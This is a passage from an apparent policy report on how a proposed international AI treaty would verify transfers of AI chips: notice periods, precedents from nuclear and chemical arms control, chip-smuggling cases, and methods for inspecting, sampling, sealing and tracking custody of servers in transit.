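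A late veto would cause practical problems, and nothing in the text prevents one on 25 March, when the servers would be halfway across an ocean. The draft should at least require a veto to arrive before packing starts and to cite a listed ground. It might also exempt domestic moves from the veto, since it's hard to imagine either government letting its main rival decide whether chips may travel from Virginia to Ohio, or from Beijing to Guizhou.

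### When no answer comes

The September draft specifies what happens if the monitoring body doesn't respond, but only for training runs. A Party must report a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before starting it, and the run counts as approved if the body doesn't respond within 30 days. The body can extend this period any number of times by giving notice that it needs more time, and the Party can appeal to the Director or the Executive Council against excessive delay. The November draft drops this rule and requires written approval for a run of that size from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

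Neither draft says what happens if the monitoring body does not respond to notice of a transfer. Under the September version, a sender who had invited the inspectors and heard nothing could argue that they had been given the opportunity to observe, which satisfies paragraph 6. Article VI would still require authorisation. The sender would reply that a presumption of approval covers the case, and the monitoring body would answer that a presumption only guides a decision and cannot replace one. Under the November text, the transfer is blocked for as long as the monitoring body does not respond, and the sender has no right of appeal.

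The monitoring body would fail to answer some notices. At 214 transfers a day, about 3,000 notices would be open at any time. If the body missed its deadline for 5 percent of notices, 11 consignments a day, containing more than 5,000 chips, would be left without a decision.

If the office's silence counts as approval, those chips would ship unexamined, and a dishonest Party would have a reason to send many notices in the hope that the office would miss the important one. Counting silence as refusal prevents this, but a Council member or an obstructive official could then block a rival's shipment through delay, without ever having to justify it.

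The cost of delay helps to decide between them. During the notice period the servers can keep working in Hall 2, so a wait the owner has planned for costs little. Once the servers are packed, they earn nothing. If they are worth $250 million and last three to six years, each idle day wastes between $114,000 and $228,000. A month's delay would cost $3.4 million to $6.8 million, or up to about 3 percent of their value. That loss is real but tolerable when the alternative is letting 8,000 chips go unchecked.

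So a large transfer should not go ahead just because the staff have not answered. If there is no answer by day 10, the decision should pass to the Director-General, who should have to approve the transfer or give written reasons for holding it by day 14, and renew those reasons every two weeks. For a small move between two declared facilities of the same Party, silence could safely count as approval, provided that somebody compares the serial numbers on arrival. These rules would still not help a Party if a Council member was determined to stop its shipment.

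The sender can also obstruct inspections. State A could invite inspectors and then lose their visa applications, or bring packing forward by three days after they had booked flights. It would then claim that they had missed their opportunity. The treaty should let the monitoring body decide whether they had a real opportunity to attend. It should also bar the sender from bringing a date forward without consent. Postponements are less dangerous, but a string of them could wear inspectors down. The IAEA's template requires states to report delays as soon as possible and to give the new dates if known.

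### Notice periods in nuclear, chemical and missile treaties

The drafters' 14-day notice period is one of several options. Existing rules set periods from two days to a month, and the rules that let an authority refuse have some of the longest.

| Rule | Notice | Counted back from | Can the recipient of the notice refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards, exports | 2 weeks | Preparation for shipping | No |
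| IAEA safeguards, imports | 7 days | Unpacking | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 1 | 30 days | Transfer | No |
| New START, new solid-fuelled missiles | 48 hours | Leaving the factory | No |
| US exception for advanced computing items | 25 days | Export | Yes |
| Malaysian AI chip directive | 30 days | Export, transhipment or transit | Yes |
| MIRI, November 2025 | 14 days | "Planned transfer" | Yes |

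The nuclear rule is the best support for 14 days, because the IAEA uses its two weeks for much the same work of identifying, checking and sealing a cargo. The rule remains in force in about 180 states. It applies only above one "effective kilogram", a unit that adjusts weight for danger, much as the H100-equivalent adjusts the number of chips for their performance. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so one effective kilogram is about 1.2 kilograms at 90 percent enrichment and 625 kilograms at the 4 percent typical of reactor fuel.

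INFCIRC/153 also covers split shipments. If a state sends several lots to the same country within three months, each below the limit but together above it, it must announce them all. Under a similar rule, a sender could not avoid giving notice by dividing the 1,000 servers into pairs.

The nuclear rule is lighter than paragraph 6 in two ways. It requires advance notice only for international transfers, while movements inside a country appear in accounting reports due within 30 days of the end of the month. And if two weeks' notice would delay a shipment, the template lets a state give shorter notice by telephone, as long as the agency still has time to act. Reports of shipments and receipts don't always agree, and the template has the agency send each state a twice-yearly list of those it could not match. A chip inspectorate would need to find such mismatches much sooner, because 8,000 chips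 could finish a prohibited training run in 35 hours.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a longer notice period and originally allowed no exceptions. Schedule 1 covers the most dangerous substances, including nerve agents and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. Both member states must give the inspectorate 30 days' notice before one transfers any amount of these to the other. The recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. Each state must also report the year's transfers in detail within 90 days of the end of that year.

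The lack of a minimum quantity soon caused trouble. Laboratories use tiny amounts of saxitoxin to test for shellfish poisoning, and a clinic or fishery facing an outbreak cannot wait a month. On 31 October 1999, two and a half years after the convention took effect, its members added an exception for medical and diagnostic shipments of 5 milligrams or less, which need notice only by the time of transfer, according to the official text published by the OPCW. Paragraph 6 also lacks a minimum, so small, urgent shipments of repair parts would face the same delay. The drafters could include an exception for them from the start.

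Having both states report a transfer reveals errors but doesn't prevent them. Twenty-five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) added guidance on how states should resolve discrepancies in their transfer figures.

Missile treaties used much shorter periods. Under New START, the US-Russian agreement in force from 2011 to February 2026, each side gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory and then reported its arrival. Its predecessor, START I, also relied on routine notices of movements, and under both treaties the two sides exchanged notices through permanently staffed centres in Washington and Moscow. The notices were meant to help the other side follow the missiles by satellite and to give inspectors an accurate picture of each base. They were not requests for permission. Two days' notice is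 enough for satellite monitoring, but too short for inspectors who have to fly in and count servers.

The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices of all kinds in New START's first 12 years, or about six a day. The chip inspectorate would receive some 36 times as many, even without counting repairs. The exchange was also easy to stop. Russia stopped sending most notices when it suspended its participation in 2023, and the United States withheld its own a few months later. An agreement led by the United States and China would face the same risk, and a country that stopped receiving notices would have to assume that chips were moving.

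These precedents suggest that 14 days is long enough to send inspectors to watch a shipment, provided that the Parties have already accepted those inspectors, but short for a contested decision. None of the three international systems gives its inspectorate the power to refuse, so the November draft would require its monitoring body to do more than the IAEA does in the same two weeks. A 30-day period would cause little disruption to a move like that of the 1,000 servers, because the owner would have spent months preparing the new hall anyway. For a single replacement server, even 14 days is too long. It would make more sense to vary the period with the size of the transfer than to set one period for both.

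### The American and Malaysian rules for AI chips

Two governments already have notice rules for AI chips, though only to control exports. The American one, BIS's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024), lets companies send certain advanced chips and computers to China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes without a licence if they notify the bureau at least 25 days before export. It would not cover the 1,000 servers, because it excludes data-centre chips with a Total Processing Performance of 4,800 or more, and an H100 has more than three times that.

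The procedure is still worth copying. The exporter needs a written purchase order and must submit the chip's performance figures and a data sheet showing how the maker markets it. BIS then has 25 days from registration to contact the exporter. If it doesn't, its online tracking system shows on the 25th day either a confirmation number to enter in the export declaration or an instruction to apply for a licence, so the exporter doesn't have to guess what silence means. One notice can also cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same customer, up to the quantity and value it states, which is close to the standing notices that a chip treaty would need.

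The rule allows the clock to stop during a natural disaster, a computer failure lasting several days, or a lapse in government funding. The federal funding lapse that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, so an answer to a notice registered that morning could have taken 68 days. An international inspectorate that depends on contributions from two rival governments should not have a clause like this.

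In April 2024, BIS split the exception, keeping the notice requirement for sales to China and similar destinations and dropping it for many other countries. BIS's *License Exceptions*, the part of the regulations that contains the exception, still listed it in August 2026. The rule is more useful for designing a deadline than for catching smugglers, because it covers the less powerful products and relies on exporters to give notice.

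Malaysia's experience is more relevant to enforcement. On 14 July 2025 its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* that shipments of these chips would need a permit with immediate effect. The underlying directive relies on a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Under that law, anyone who knows or suspects that goods will contribute to the spread of such weapons must notify the authorities 30 days before shipping them. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* links the measure to worries that traders were using the country to get around US export controls.

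The announcement and the directive differ. *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), an analysis by the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, points out that on a plain reading the 30-day duty applies only when the exporter knows or suspects a link to such weapons. A trader who sends servers to an ordinary AI company might therefore not have to give notice. The directive is also broader than the announcement in one respect, since it covers advanced AI chips from any country. When the authorities receive a notice, they decide whether to approve the shipment, and the exporter must then obtain a permit. A company that deliberately fails to notify risks a fine of up to 20 million ringgit (roughly $5 million), or about 2 percent of the value of the 8,000 chips. Individuals also face up to 10 years in prison.

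Malaysia reported the measure to the World Trade Organization in July 2026, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists it as still in force. But later events suggest that the government has struggled to apply it. In mid-November 2026, MITI said it had never cleared Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, or its Malaysian affiliate Speedmatrix. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the ministry and the customs department were still trying to find out whether chips the two companies had imported had left the country. A deputy minister then promised a review of AI chip shipments, as Alhadjri and Zain (2026) report in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

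Nearly two weeks later, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that officials lacked proper records of the country's chip customers, CNA reported in *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). He had therefore asked Washington for the importers' names so that Malaysia could stop unauthorised re-exports, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

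Malaysia required notice of chips leaving the country without first recording who had them. A smuggler would not file, and officials had no list that could reveal the missing notice. Unlike Malaysia's rule, Paragraph 6 applies whatever the sender knows or suspects, and the register also gives inspectors a list to check. During the treaty's first 120 days, though, before the registers were due, inspectors would be in much the same position as the Malaysian customs officers.

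### Who sees the notice, and when

Anyone who reads the full notice learns where $250 million of equipment will be on which days. One server is worth about $250,000 and two people can lift it with some help, so a thief would not need to take the whole cargo. A hostile government might be more interested in the pattern of notices, which would show where a rival was building up computing capacity.

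Nuclear regulators deal with this by releasing details in stages. Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule *Requirement for advance notice and protection of export shipments*, exports of less sensitive nuclear material require written notice 10 days before transport, preferably by email. For more sensitive cargoes, the NRC also requires telephone calls two days before departure, two hours before departure and on arrival, and another if the schedule changes by more than six hours. Callers must use a secure line for classified details.

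A chip notice could be split in the same way. The monitoring body needs the serial numbers early because checking them takes time, and they are of little use to a thief. The body can do most of its work without the departure time and the route to the port, which a thief would find valuable.

| Reader | Details | When |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer office of the monitoring body | Everything except the exact departure time and route | 14 days before packing |
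| Authorities of the two Parties | The same | When each files its notice |
| Executive Council members | Sites, quantity, reason and week of travel | 14 days before packing |
| Assigned inspectors | Serial list, hall and packing times | 4 days before packing |
| Carrier and escort | Pick-up time and route | 2 days before departure |
| Transfer office and inspectors | Exact departure time and route | 2 days before departure |
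| Public | Quarterly totals for each country | After arrival |

The two Council members need to know what is moving to use a veto sensibly, but the notices would give each of them regular reports on the other's data centres. The MIRI drafts disagree about a similar question for training runs. Under the September draft, the monitoring body would keep its information to itself unless it found a violation, while under the November draft it would share the details with the United States and China so that they could verify compliance independently. Neither draft has a rule for transfer notices. Telling the members the sites, quantities and week of travel would be enough for them to decide, and a member could ask for more if it gave a reason.

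What to publish is easier to settle. The IAEA's template lets the agency publish approximate totals of nuclear material and a list of facilities, but has no provision for publishing individual shipments. START I was stricter about site data. The two sides exchanged the coordinates and diagrams of their missile sites under a classified agreement, as the notes on If Anyone Builds It mention.

If the sender withholds the route until two days before departure, the monitoring body has little time to examine it. The sender could instead file two or three acceptable routes with the original notice, let the monitoring body check them all, and name the chosen one two days before departure. The approval should also cover a window of perhaps ten days instead of a single date. If the sender learned on 17 March that the plan had leaked, it could hold the cargo in Hall 2 for a few days and change the route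 without starting another 14-day wait.

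## Observing a transfer: identifying, counting and sealing the chips

Paragraph 6 lets inspectors observe a transfer, but neither MIRI draft describes what they should do there. Watching workers load crates onto a lorry would satisfy the text but show only that crates had left the building. To establish that the crates hold 8,000 working H100s, inspectors have to examine the servers before anyone packs them and then make sure nobody opens the crates.

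### From Hall 2 to the new racks

In the example, technicians empty Hall 2 from 15 to 18 March, packing 250 servers a day. An observed transfer could run as follows.

1. The owner moves its work off the servers, removes their storage drives and disconnects the hall from outside networks. The servers stay in their racks with the power on.
2. Inspectors have all 8,000 chips identify themselves electronically, compare the answers with the notice and State A's register, and run a timed calculation on every server.
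3. Technicians unplug the servers one at a time. An inspector scans each label and opens a few servers, chosen at random, to look at the chips.
4. Technicians pack the servers, four to a crate. An inspector counts them, weighs the crate, seals it and photographs the seal.
5. At B-03, other inspectors compare the seals with the photographs, count and weigh the crates, and test a random selection of servers on a bench.
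6. Technicians install the servers, and inspectors repeat the electronic checks on all 8,000 chips as soon as the racks have power.

Unplugging the servers in step 3 also helps check which chips each one contains. When a server loses power, the eight chips that the notice lists for its label should stop responding, and no others. This check adds almost no work, because the technicians have to unplug the servers anyway. At 250 servers a day, they would unplug one about every two minutes.

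Even an honest shipment will contain some dead chips. At a failure rate of 1 to 9 percent a year, and with a week to replace each failed chip, between 2 and 14 of the 8,000 would be dead on any given day. A dead chip can't identify itself, but under the draft it still counts as a working chip. Inspectors should examine dead chips by eye, seal them separately and list them. If the sender presented 60 dead chips, the inspectors would have good reason to hold the cargo while they checked the repair records.

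### What each kind of identification proves

Inspectors have four main ways to identify a chip, and each can be fooled in a different way.

| Method | What a pass shows | How a fake could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Somebody attached this number to this box | Labels come off one box and go onto another |
| Serial number read electronically | Working electronics report this number | Altered software or memory can report any number |
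| Cryptographic attestation | The machine can reach this chip's secret key | Somebody has extracted the key, or the real chip is answering from elsewhere |
| Timed test run | The machine can reach hardware of about the right speed | Any other H100 passes |

Cryptographic attestation depends on a secret number, the private key, which the manufacturer fixes inside the chip. NVIDIA builds such a key into each H100. The manufacturer also signs a certificate for a matching public key, which anyone may see. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the challenge with its private key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and an earlier signature can't be reused because each challenge is new.

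The best-known weakness is that someone could extract the private key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat this as the main security problem for chips that would report their own location, since anyone with the key could fake the report. They also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against well-resourced states, the opponents a treaty has to plan for.

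A simpler trick is to leave the key in the real chip in another country and have a cheap computer inside a dummy server forward the challenge to it and return its answer. The owner should therefore disconnect the hall from outside networks first. Where that is impossible, inspectors can time the replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip to a chip 1,000 kilometres away delays the answer by at least 10 milliseconds.

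The certificates also create a political problem. Chinese inspectors would depend on an American company's certificates to check H100s, and American inspectors would depend on Huawei's to check its chips. A manufacturer under government pressure could certify an extra key for a chip that doesn't exist. The monitoring body could reduce this risk by recording public keys itself, at the factory for new chips and in the first register for old ones. A public key is also a better identifier than a serial number.

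A timed test run shows that the hardware can do the work. The inspectors supply random starting data, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and measure how long the calculation takes. At half its maximum speed, an H100 would finish 10^17 operations in 16-bit format in just over three minutes, while an A100, the previous generation of NVIDIA chip, would need more than ten at half of its own maximum. Inspectors cannot use the test to tell one H100 from another, though. If B-03 already owned H100s, it could present those in place of missing ones, and every machine would run at the right speed.

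Inspectors should therefore combine attestation with the timed run. With outside networks disconnected, a fake could pass both tests only if it contained the right key and a chip about as fast as an H100. Someone who extracted the keys from 40 stolen chips would still need 40 similar chips to put in their place, which removes most of the reason for the theft.

### The dummy servers

A criminal case in New York shows how badly an inspection can fail when it relies on labels and counting. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers containing NVIDIA chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for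 its own use. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At $250,000 a server, that would be about 2,000 servers, roughly twice the invented shipment.

The defendants allegedly placed thousands of non-working replica servers where the buyer claimed to be storing its purchases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors allege that the staff were looking at replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Some of the same replicas were in a warehouse again that December for a US Department of Commerce inspection, after one defendant and a broker had allegedly put new labels and serial number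 stickers on them.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. The charges against the other two men remain allegations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, the third defendant has not appeared in court, and the company is not a defendant.

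Switching on a replica would have exposed the substitution, because a machine that doesn't work can't answer a challenge or complete a calculation. The auditors would have needed to test only a few servers. If every server in the warehouse was a replica, the first test would have found one, and if half were, five random tests would have found at least one with 97 percent probability. Counting all 2,107 boxes was much more work and could not have revealed the substitution, because the replicas had the right shape and labels.

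A visit to the site where the servers were supposed to run might also have exposed the alleged diversion. If each server drew 10 kilowatts, 2,107 of them would need about 21 megawatts before cooling, and a power supply that large is hard to fake. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China (2026)*, a summary of the indictment, describes allegations that the buyer used false leases to appear to have enough data-centre space.

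Taiwanese prosecutors described a similar deception in August 2026. Focus Taiwan reports that the suppliers required site inspections for orders of more than eight servers. The defendants allegedly concealed that their site lacked the electricity and bandwidth for the 130 servers they had ordered. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors say 74 of these reached China. An inspector checking whether a receiver has enough power should therefore look at the grid connection and the meter, because a lease or a letter is weak evidence.

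The summary of the indictment also alleges that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with the buyer's executives to manage access during audits. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reports a further allegation that one auditor received photographs and videos of the staged servers while being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense. A treaty should not count pictures from the sender as observation. The monitoring body should choose the inspectors, send them in pairs, change the pairs often and pay all their expenses.

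### How many servers to test

In Hall 2, inspectors can test every server because all are in racks with power. At B-03, the servers arrive in crates, and testing one means unpacking it, carrying it to a bench and connecting it. Inspectors need to know how many servers they can leave untested until installation.

Suppose that D of the N servers are fake and that inspectors test n of them, chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses one particular fake is 1 − n/N. Given that it has missed the first, the chance that it also misses a second is 1 − n/(N − 1), and so on for all D. Replacing each of these denominators with their average, N − (D − 1)/2, gives a good approximation:

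chance of missing every fake ≈ (1 − n ÷ (N − (D − 1)/2))^D

For 95 percent confidence of finding at least one fake, this chance must be no more than 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/D)) × (N − (D − 1)/2)

For the 1,000 servers, with times from the formula for reaching the Strict Threshold:

| Fake servers | H100s missing | Time to the Strict Threshold | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
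| 100 | 800 | 15 days | 29 |
| 50 | 400 | 29 days | 57 |
| 10 | 80 | 146 days | 258 |
| 5 | 40 | 292 days | 450 |
| 3 | 24 | 16 months | 631 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 years | 950 |

Sampling easily detects large thefts but not small ones, so the inspectors have to decide how large a loss they need to catch before installation. If 50 servers went missing and started a prohibited run on 19 March, the day the cargo left, they could finish on 17 April, five days after the rest arrived at B-03, so inspectors would need to discover the theft almost immediately. Five servers would need until early January, which leaves plenty of time for the full check in step 6 to detect the loss.

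Fifty-seven tests on arrival are therefore enough, as long as the full check follows within a few weeks. If a bench test takes half an hour and the inspectors have four benches, 57 tests take one working day and 450 take seven. Keeping the whole cargo idle for those seven days would cost $0.8 million to $1.6 million, a high price for finding five missing servers a few weeks sooner.

Small thefts matter more when they are repeated. A sample of 57 has only a 25 percent chance of including at least one of five fakes. If a sender took five servers from each of ten such shipments, the chance of catching at least one theft would rise to about 95 percent, but by then most of the 50 servers might already be running. Three servers are also enough to make an undeclared covered cluster, so inspectors should still do the full check at installation even if the sample was clean.

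Theft is hardest to detect when the thief empties a few servers completely. If the thief instead took one chip from each of 40 servers, inspectors would have 40 defective servers to find rather than five. A sample of 71 servers would then be enough, provided that inspectors tested all eight chips in every server they selected.

The formula assumes that every server has the same chance of selection and that the test detects every fake among the servers checked. To meet the first condition, inspectors should draw the numbers themselves after the crates have arrived. The August 2025 audit failed the second. It appears to have covered every box in the warehouse, but this did not help because the check was wrong.

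### Seals and what they can't show

A seal is a numbered device that nobody should be able to remove and refit without leaving a trace. An intact seal is therefore evidence that a crate has stayed shut, although the seal does not physically prevent anyone from opening it. For decades, the IAEA's standard seal was a metal capsule closed over the ends of a wire. Inspectors recorded the random marks inside each capsule before using it, so that they could detect a counterfeit with the right number but the wrong marks. Other types use a loop of optical fibre with a pattern that is hard to copy, or electronics that log the time of every opening.

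The example transfer would need 250 seals, one for each crate of four servers. The IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. If factories packed the world's 44,000 new chips a day in crates of 32, inspectors would use that many seals in less than three weeks. Cheap seals that inspectors can check on the spot with a hand-held reader would suit this work better than seals that have to go back to a laboratory.

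The most important limit of a seal is that it only guarantees that the crate's contents stay the same, even if they are dummy servers. Inspectors must therefore test the servers before sealing the crate, and the same inspectors should keep the servers in sight until they close the seals. If they leave 20 tested servers unwatched, even for a lunch break, they should test those 20 again.

A seal also protects only the part of the container it is attached to, so somebody could remove the back panel or the hinges instead. The crate should be designed so that nobody can get in without going through the seal or visibly damaging the wood, and inspectors at B-03 should check all six sides. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States found that they could defeat many commercial seals quickly with ordinary tools, and a state's technicians would have far longer during a 24-day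 journey.

A second seal across the lid of each server would make it harder to remove a chip, because anyone who got into the crate would have to defeat that seal too. It would also help show that the machine on the bench at B-03 is the one that passed in Hall 2. The disadvantage is that a technician would have to break the seal to make a later repair, and somebody would have to replace it.

Seals also break by accident. If rough handling damaged 1 percent of the 250 seals, two or three crates would arrive with broken ones. Treating each as a theft would soon frustrate everyone, and ignoring them would let a thief blame a broken seal on rough handling. It would be simpler to test every server in those crates, which would add about ten tests to the 57.

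An enclosure could also react to tampering. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and controls what it may do, inside a casing that can destroy the chip if it detects an intrusion. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. If this worked, a stolen chip would be worthless to the thief. But because a false alarm on a bumpy road would cost the owner about $30,000 a chip, ordinary seals are the safer choice for a first treaty.

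### Inspectors, gates and cameras

These checks cover only transfers that a Party has announced. While inspectors were busy in Hall 2, somebody could load undeclared servers at another door. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem with missile factories and kept inspectors stationed at the gates, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed for 13 years. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for monitoring chip factories, and note that inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle big enough to carry a relevant missile and, in some cases, X-ray it.

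START I used the same method, which covered three missile assembly sites across both treaties. About 30 monitors lived near each site and watched the perimeter as well as the gate, so that nothing large could leave by another route. They did not enter the factory. New START dropped the practice in 2011, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

Missiles suit this method better than chips do. A missile needs a very large vehicle, so the monitors could ignore ordinary cars. An eight-chip server fits in a small van, and a single H100 module fits in a rucksack. A gate at A-14 would have to screen every vehicle and every bag, much as an airport does. The screening would be fairly easy, because the monitors would only need to spot a large, unannounced circuit board on an X-ray and could check later whether it works.

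Staffing would be the main obstacle to permanent gates at every large site. Thirty monitors at each of the 86 large sites in Epoch AI's database would come to 2,580 people, about eight times the number needed to observe transfers with resident inspectors. Permanent gates make more sense at the packaging and assembly plants, because there are few of them and nearly all new chips pass through them. They might also make sense at a few of the largest data centres.

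Cameras cost much less than inspectors and can record without breaks. The IAEA puts its cameras in tamper-evident housings and authenticates the images, which makes it hard to substitute an old recording. In Hall 2, cameras could cover the three days between the first electronic check and the packing of the last servers, when inspectors can't watch every rack. But cameras can't show whether a box contains a real server, and a recording is useful only if somebody looks at it in time. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded people preparing the dummy servers before the Commerce Department's inspection. The images became evidence in a prosecution the following March.

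Inspectors should test and seal the 1,000 servers in person, and cameras should record whenever the inspectors are away. A permanent gate would be most useful at a site where the monitoring body already suspects that chips are leaving without notice.

### What owners fear, and how to limit access

Companies have good reasons to dislike foreign inspectors in a server hall. The drives may hold customers' data or the parameters of a valuable model. The cabling shows how the company connects its chips for training, which competitors would like to know. Google designs its own chips and might not want outsiders to photograph the boards. At a military site, a government would worry about what inspectors could learn from the building, the people and the nearby equipment.

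Inspectors need to see very little of the data on the servers. Step 1 removes most of it, because the storage drives come out before the inspectors arrive and the memory attached to the chips loses its contents when the power goes off. Technicians can then restart the servers with a small test program that both sides have examined. The inspectors leave with serial numbers, signatures, running times and photographs of seals, none of which describes a model. The November draft forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a facility where they are checking a training run. Paragraph 6 has no such rule for transfers, but the drafters could add one that lets inspectors take away only these agreed records.

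Arms control offers methods for the rest. During inspections of American and Russian missiles, the host escorted the inspectors, checked their equipment and put soft covers over the warheads, which let the inspectors count them without seeing their design. At A-14, the owner could put sheets over neighbouring racks, agree on a route through the building and review each photograph before it left. The owner could also pack the servers in a separate room near the loading bay, but inspectors would then have to follow every server from its rack to that room.

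The owner might fear that an inspector's laptop carries spying software, and the inspectors might fear that a laptop supplied by the owner would accept every fake chip as genuine. One remedy is for the inspectors to bring two identical sets of test equipment. The owner picks one at random for the inspection and keeps the other to take apart. If one set contained a hidden device, the owner would have an even chance of taking that set apart.

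Military sites can largely follow the same procedure, since any that hold a covered cluster are already declared facilities open to inspection. For a departure, soldiers could bring the servers to a building at the edge of the base, where inspectors would test all of them without seeing the hall they came from. Chips that stayed behind would be left to routine inspections. An arrival is harder because the final check takes place after installation. The base could run a temporary cable from the new racks to a room outside the secure area, but inspectors would have to see enough of its route to be sure it led to those racks.

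A host could use any right to limit access to cheat, as the allegations about managed audits in the Super Micro case suggest. A workable division lets the host control what inspectors see around the cargo, while the inspectors control which servers they test, when they test them and how long they stay. If a host covers a rack that appears on the serial list, or asks inspectors to leave the room between testing and sealing, the inspectors should treat the affected servers as untested and withhold the seals.

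## Custody and routing between the two sites

Once the seals are on, the 1,000 servers are out of the inspectors' sight for 24 days. Paragraph 6 covers this part of an international transfer in one sentence, which requires the sending and receiving Parties to coordinate with the monitoring body on "routing, custody, and receipt". Scher and colleagues don't define these terms. In ordinary freight usage, routing is the cargo's path, including every stop; custody is physical possession; and receipt is formal acceptance at the destination. Paragraph 4 of the same article gives inspectors access to transport hubs, but only to monitor the gathering of chips into declared facilities, so a Party could argue that this right ends with the first 120 days.

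Suppose 20 servers are missing on 12 April. State A's records show that 1,000 left, State B's records show that 980 arrived, and both states coordinated as the draft requires. The draft does not specify which state must find the missing servers.

### Which state answers for the chips

Nuclear safeguards have had a rule since the 1970s for which state is responsible for material in transit. Under INFCIRC/153, the exporting state is responsible until the importing state takes over, which happens at the latest when the material reaches its destination. The two states agree on the exact point of handover, with no gap in responsibility. A third state doesn't become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory or travels on a ship under its flag. If a state has reason to think that material has gone missing on the way, such as a significant delay, it must send the IAEA a special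 report.

The IAEA's older rules from the 1960s, which still apply to some facilities in India, Israel and Pakistan, are stricter about exports. These rules, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), bar a state from sending safeguarded material abroad until the agency is satisfied that one of four conditions holds, such as that the agency has arranged to safeguard the material in the receiving state. This requirement is closer to the approval in MIRI's November draft than anything in INFCIRC/153.

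A chip treaty could copy the INFCIRC/153 rule almost word for word, but the two states would have to choose the handover point carefully. The example notice puts it at the moment the cargo lands in State B, which only works if somebody checks the cargo there. The 250 crates would fill about 13 forty-foot containers. Officials on the quay could check the 13 door seals within an hour, but they would have to empty every container to check the 250 crate seals. State B could therefore sign for the containers at the port and for the crates at B-03.

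Two layers of seals usually make it possible to tell where a loss occurred. If a container's seal is broken on the quay, State A is responsible for the contents. If the seal was intact on the quay but broken on arrival at B-03, State B is responsible. If the container's seal is intact at both places but a crate inside is missing, the crate probably never left State A.

The draft also doesn't specify who pays for a loss, and freight law would be a weak deterrent. Under the Hague-Visby Rules, which govern much of the world's sea freight, a carrier's liability is normally limited to the greater of about 667 special drawing rights (a unit based on a basket of currencies) per package and two per kilogram. A crate of four servers weighs roughly 600 kilograms and holds about $1 million worth of equipment. The shipping line would owe about $1,700 for losing it, unless the sender had declared its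 value. The limit for sending the same crate by air is around $22,000.

Insurance could repay the owner in full, but the 32 H100s would still be missing, and they are enough to reach the Strict Threshold in a year. Even if the owner is repaid, the responsible Party should therefore have to report the loss within a day, open the carrier's records to inspectors and keep the missing chips on its register as working chips, as the draft already requires for broken ones.

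### Five handovers

The table follows the cargo, with invented dates for the stops between departure and arrival.

| Handover | New holder | Record | Likely failure | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March, A-14 | Road carrier | List of crates and container seals, signed by the site, the driver and an inspector | A crate goes onto a lorry that isn't on the list | Count or weight mismatch |
| 20 March, port in State A | Port terminal, then shipping line | Gate log with time and weight; bill of lading | Thieves open a container at a stop on the road | Late arrival or broken seal |
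| 2 April, port in State C | Port terminal, then second shipping line | Unloading and loading lists | Someone redirects a container with new paperwork | Changed consignee, or a container missing from the second ship's list |
| 11 April, port in State B | Customs, then road carrier | State B's signature for 13 door seals | Someone swaps a container for one with a copied number | Seal doesn't match its photograph |
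| 12 April, B-03 | Site operator | Receipt for 250 crate seals | Someone has replaced servers on the way | Crate weight mismatch or failed test |

The bill of lading is the shipping line's receipt for the cargo, and it names the consignee, the party entitled to collect it. Traders often change the consignee during a voyage because they have sold the goods. The monitoring body approved these servers only for B-03, so it should treat any change of consignee as a new transfer that needs its own notice and approval. The shipping line would need instructions to hold the cargo if anyone asked for a change.

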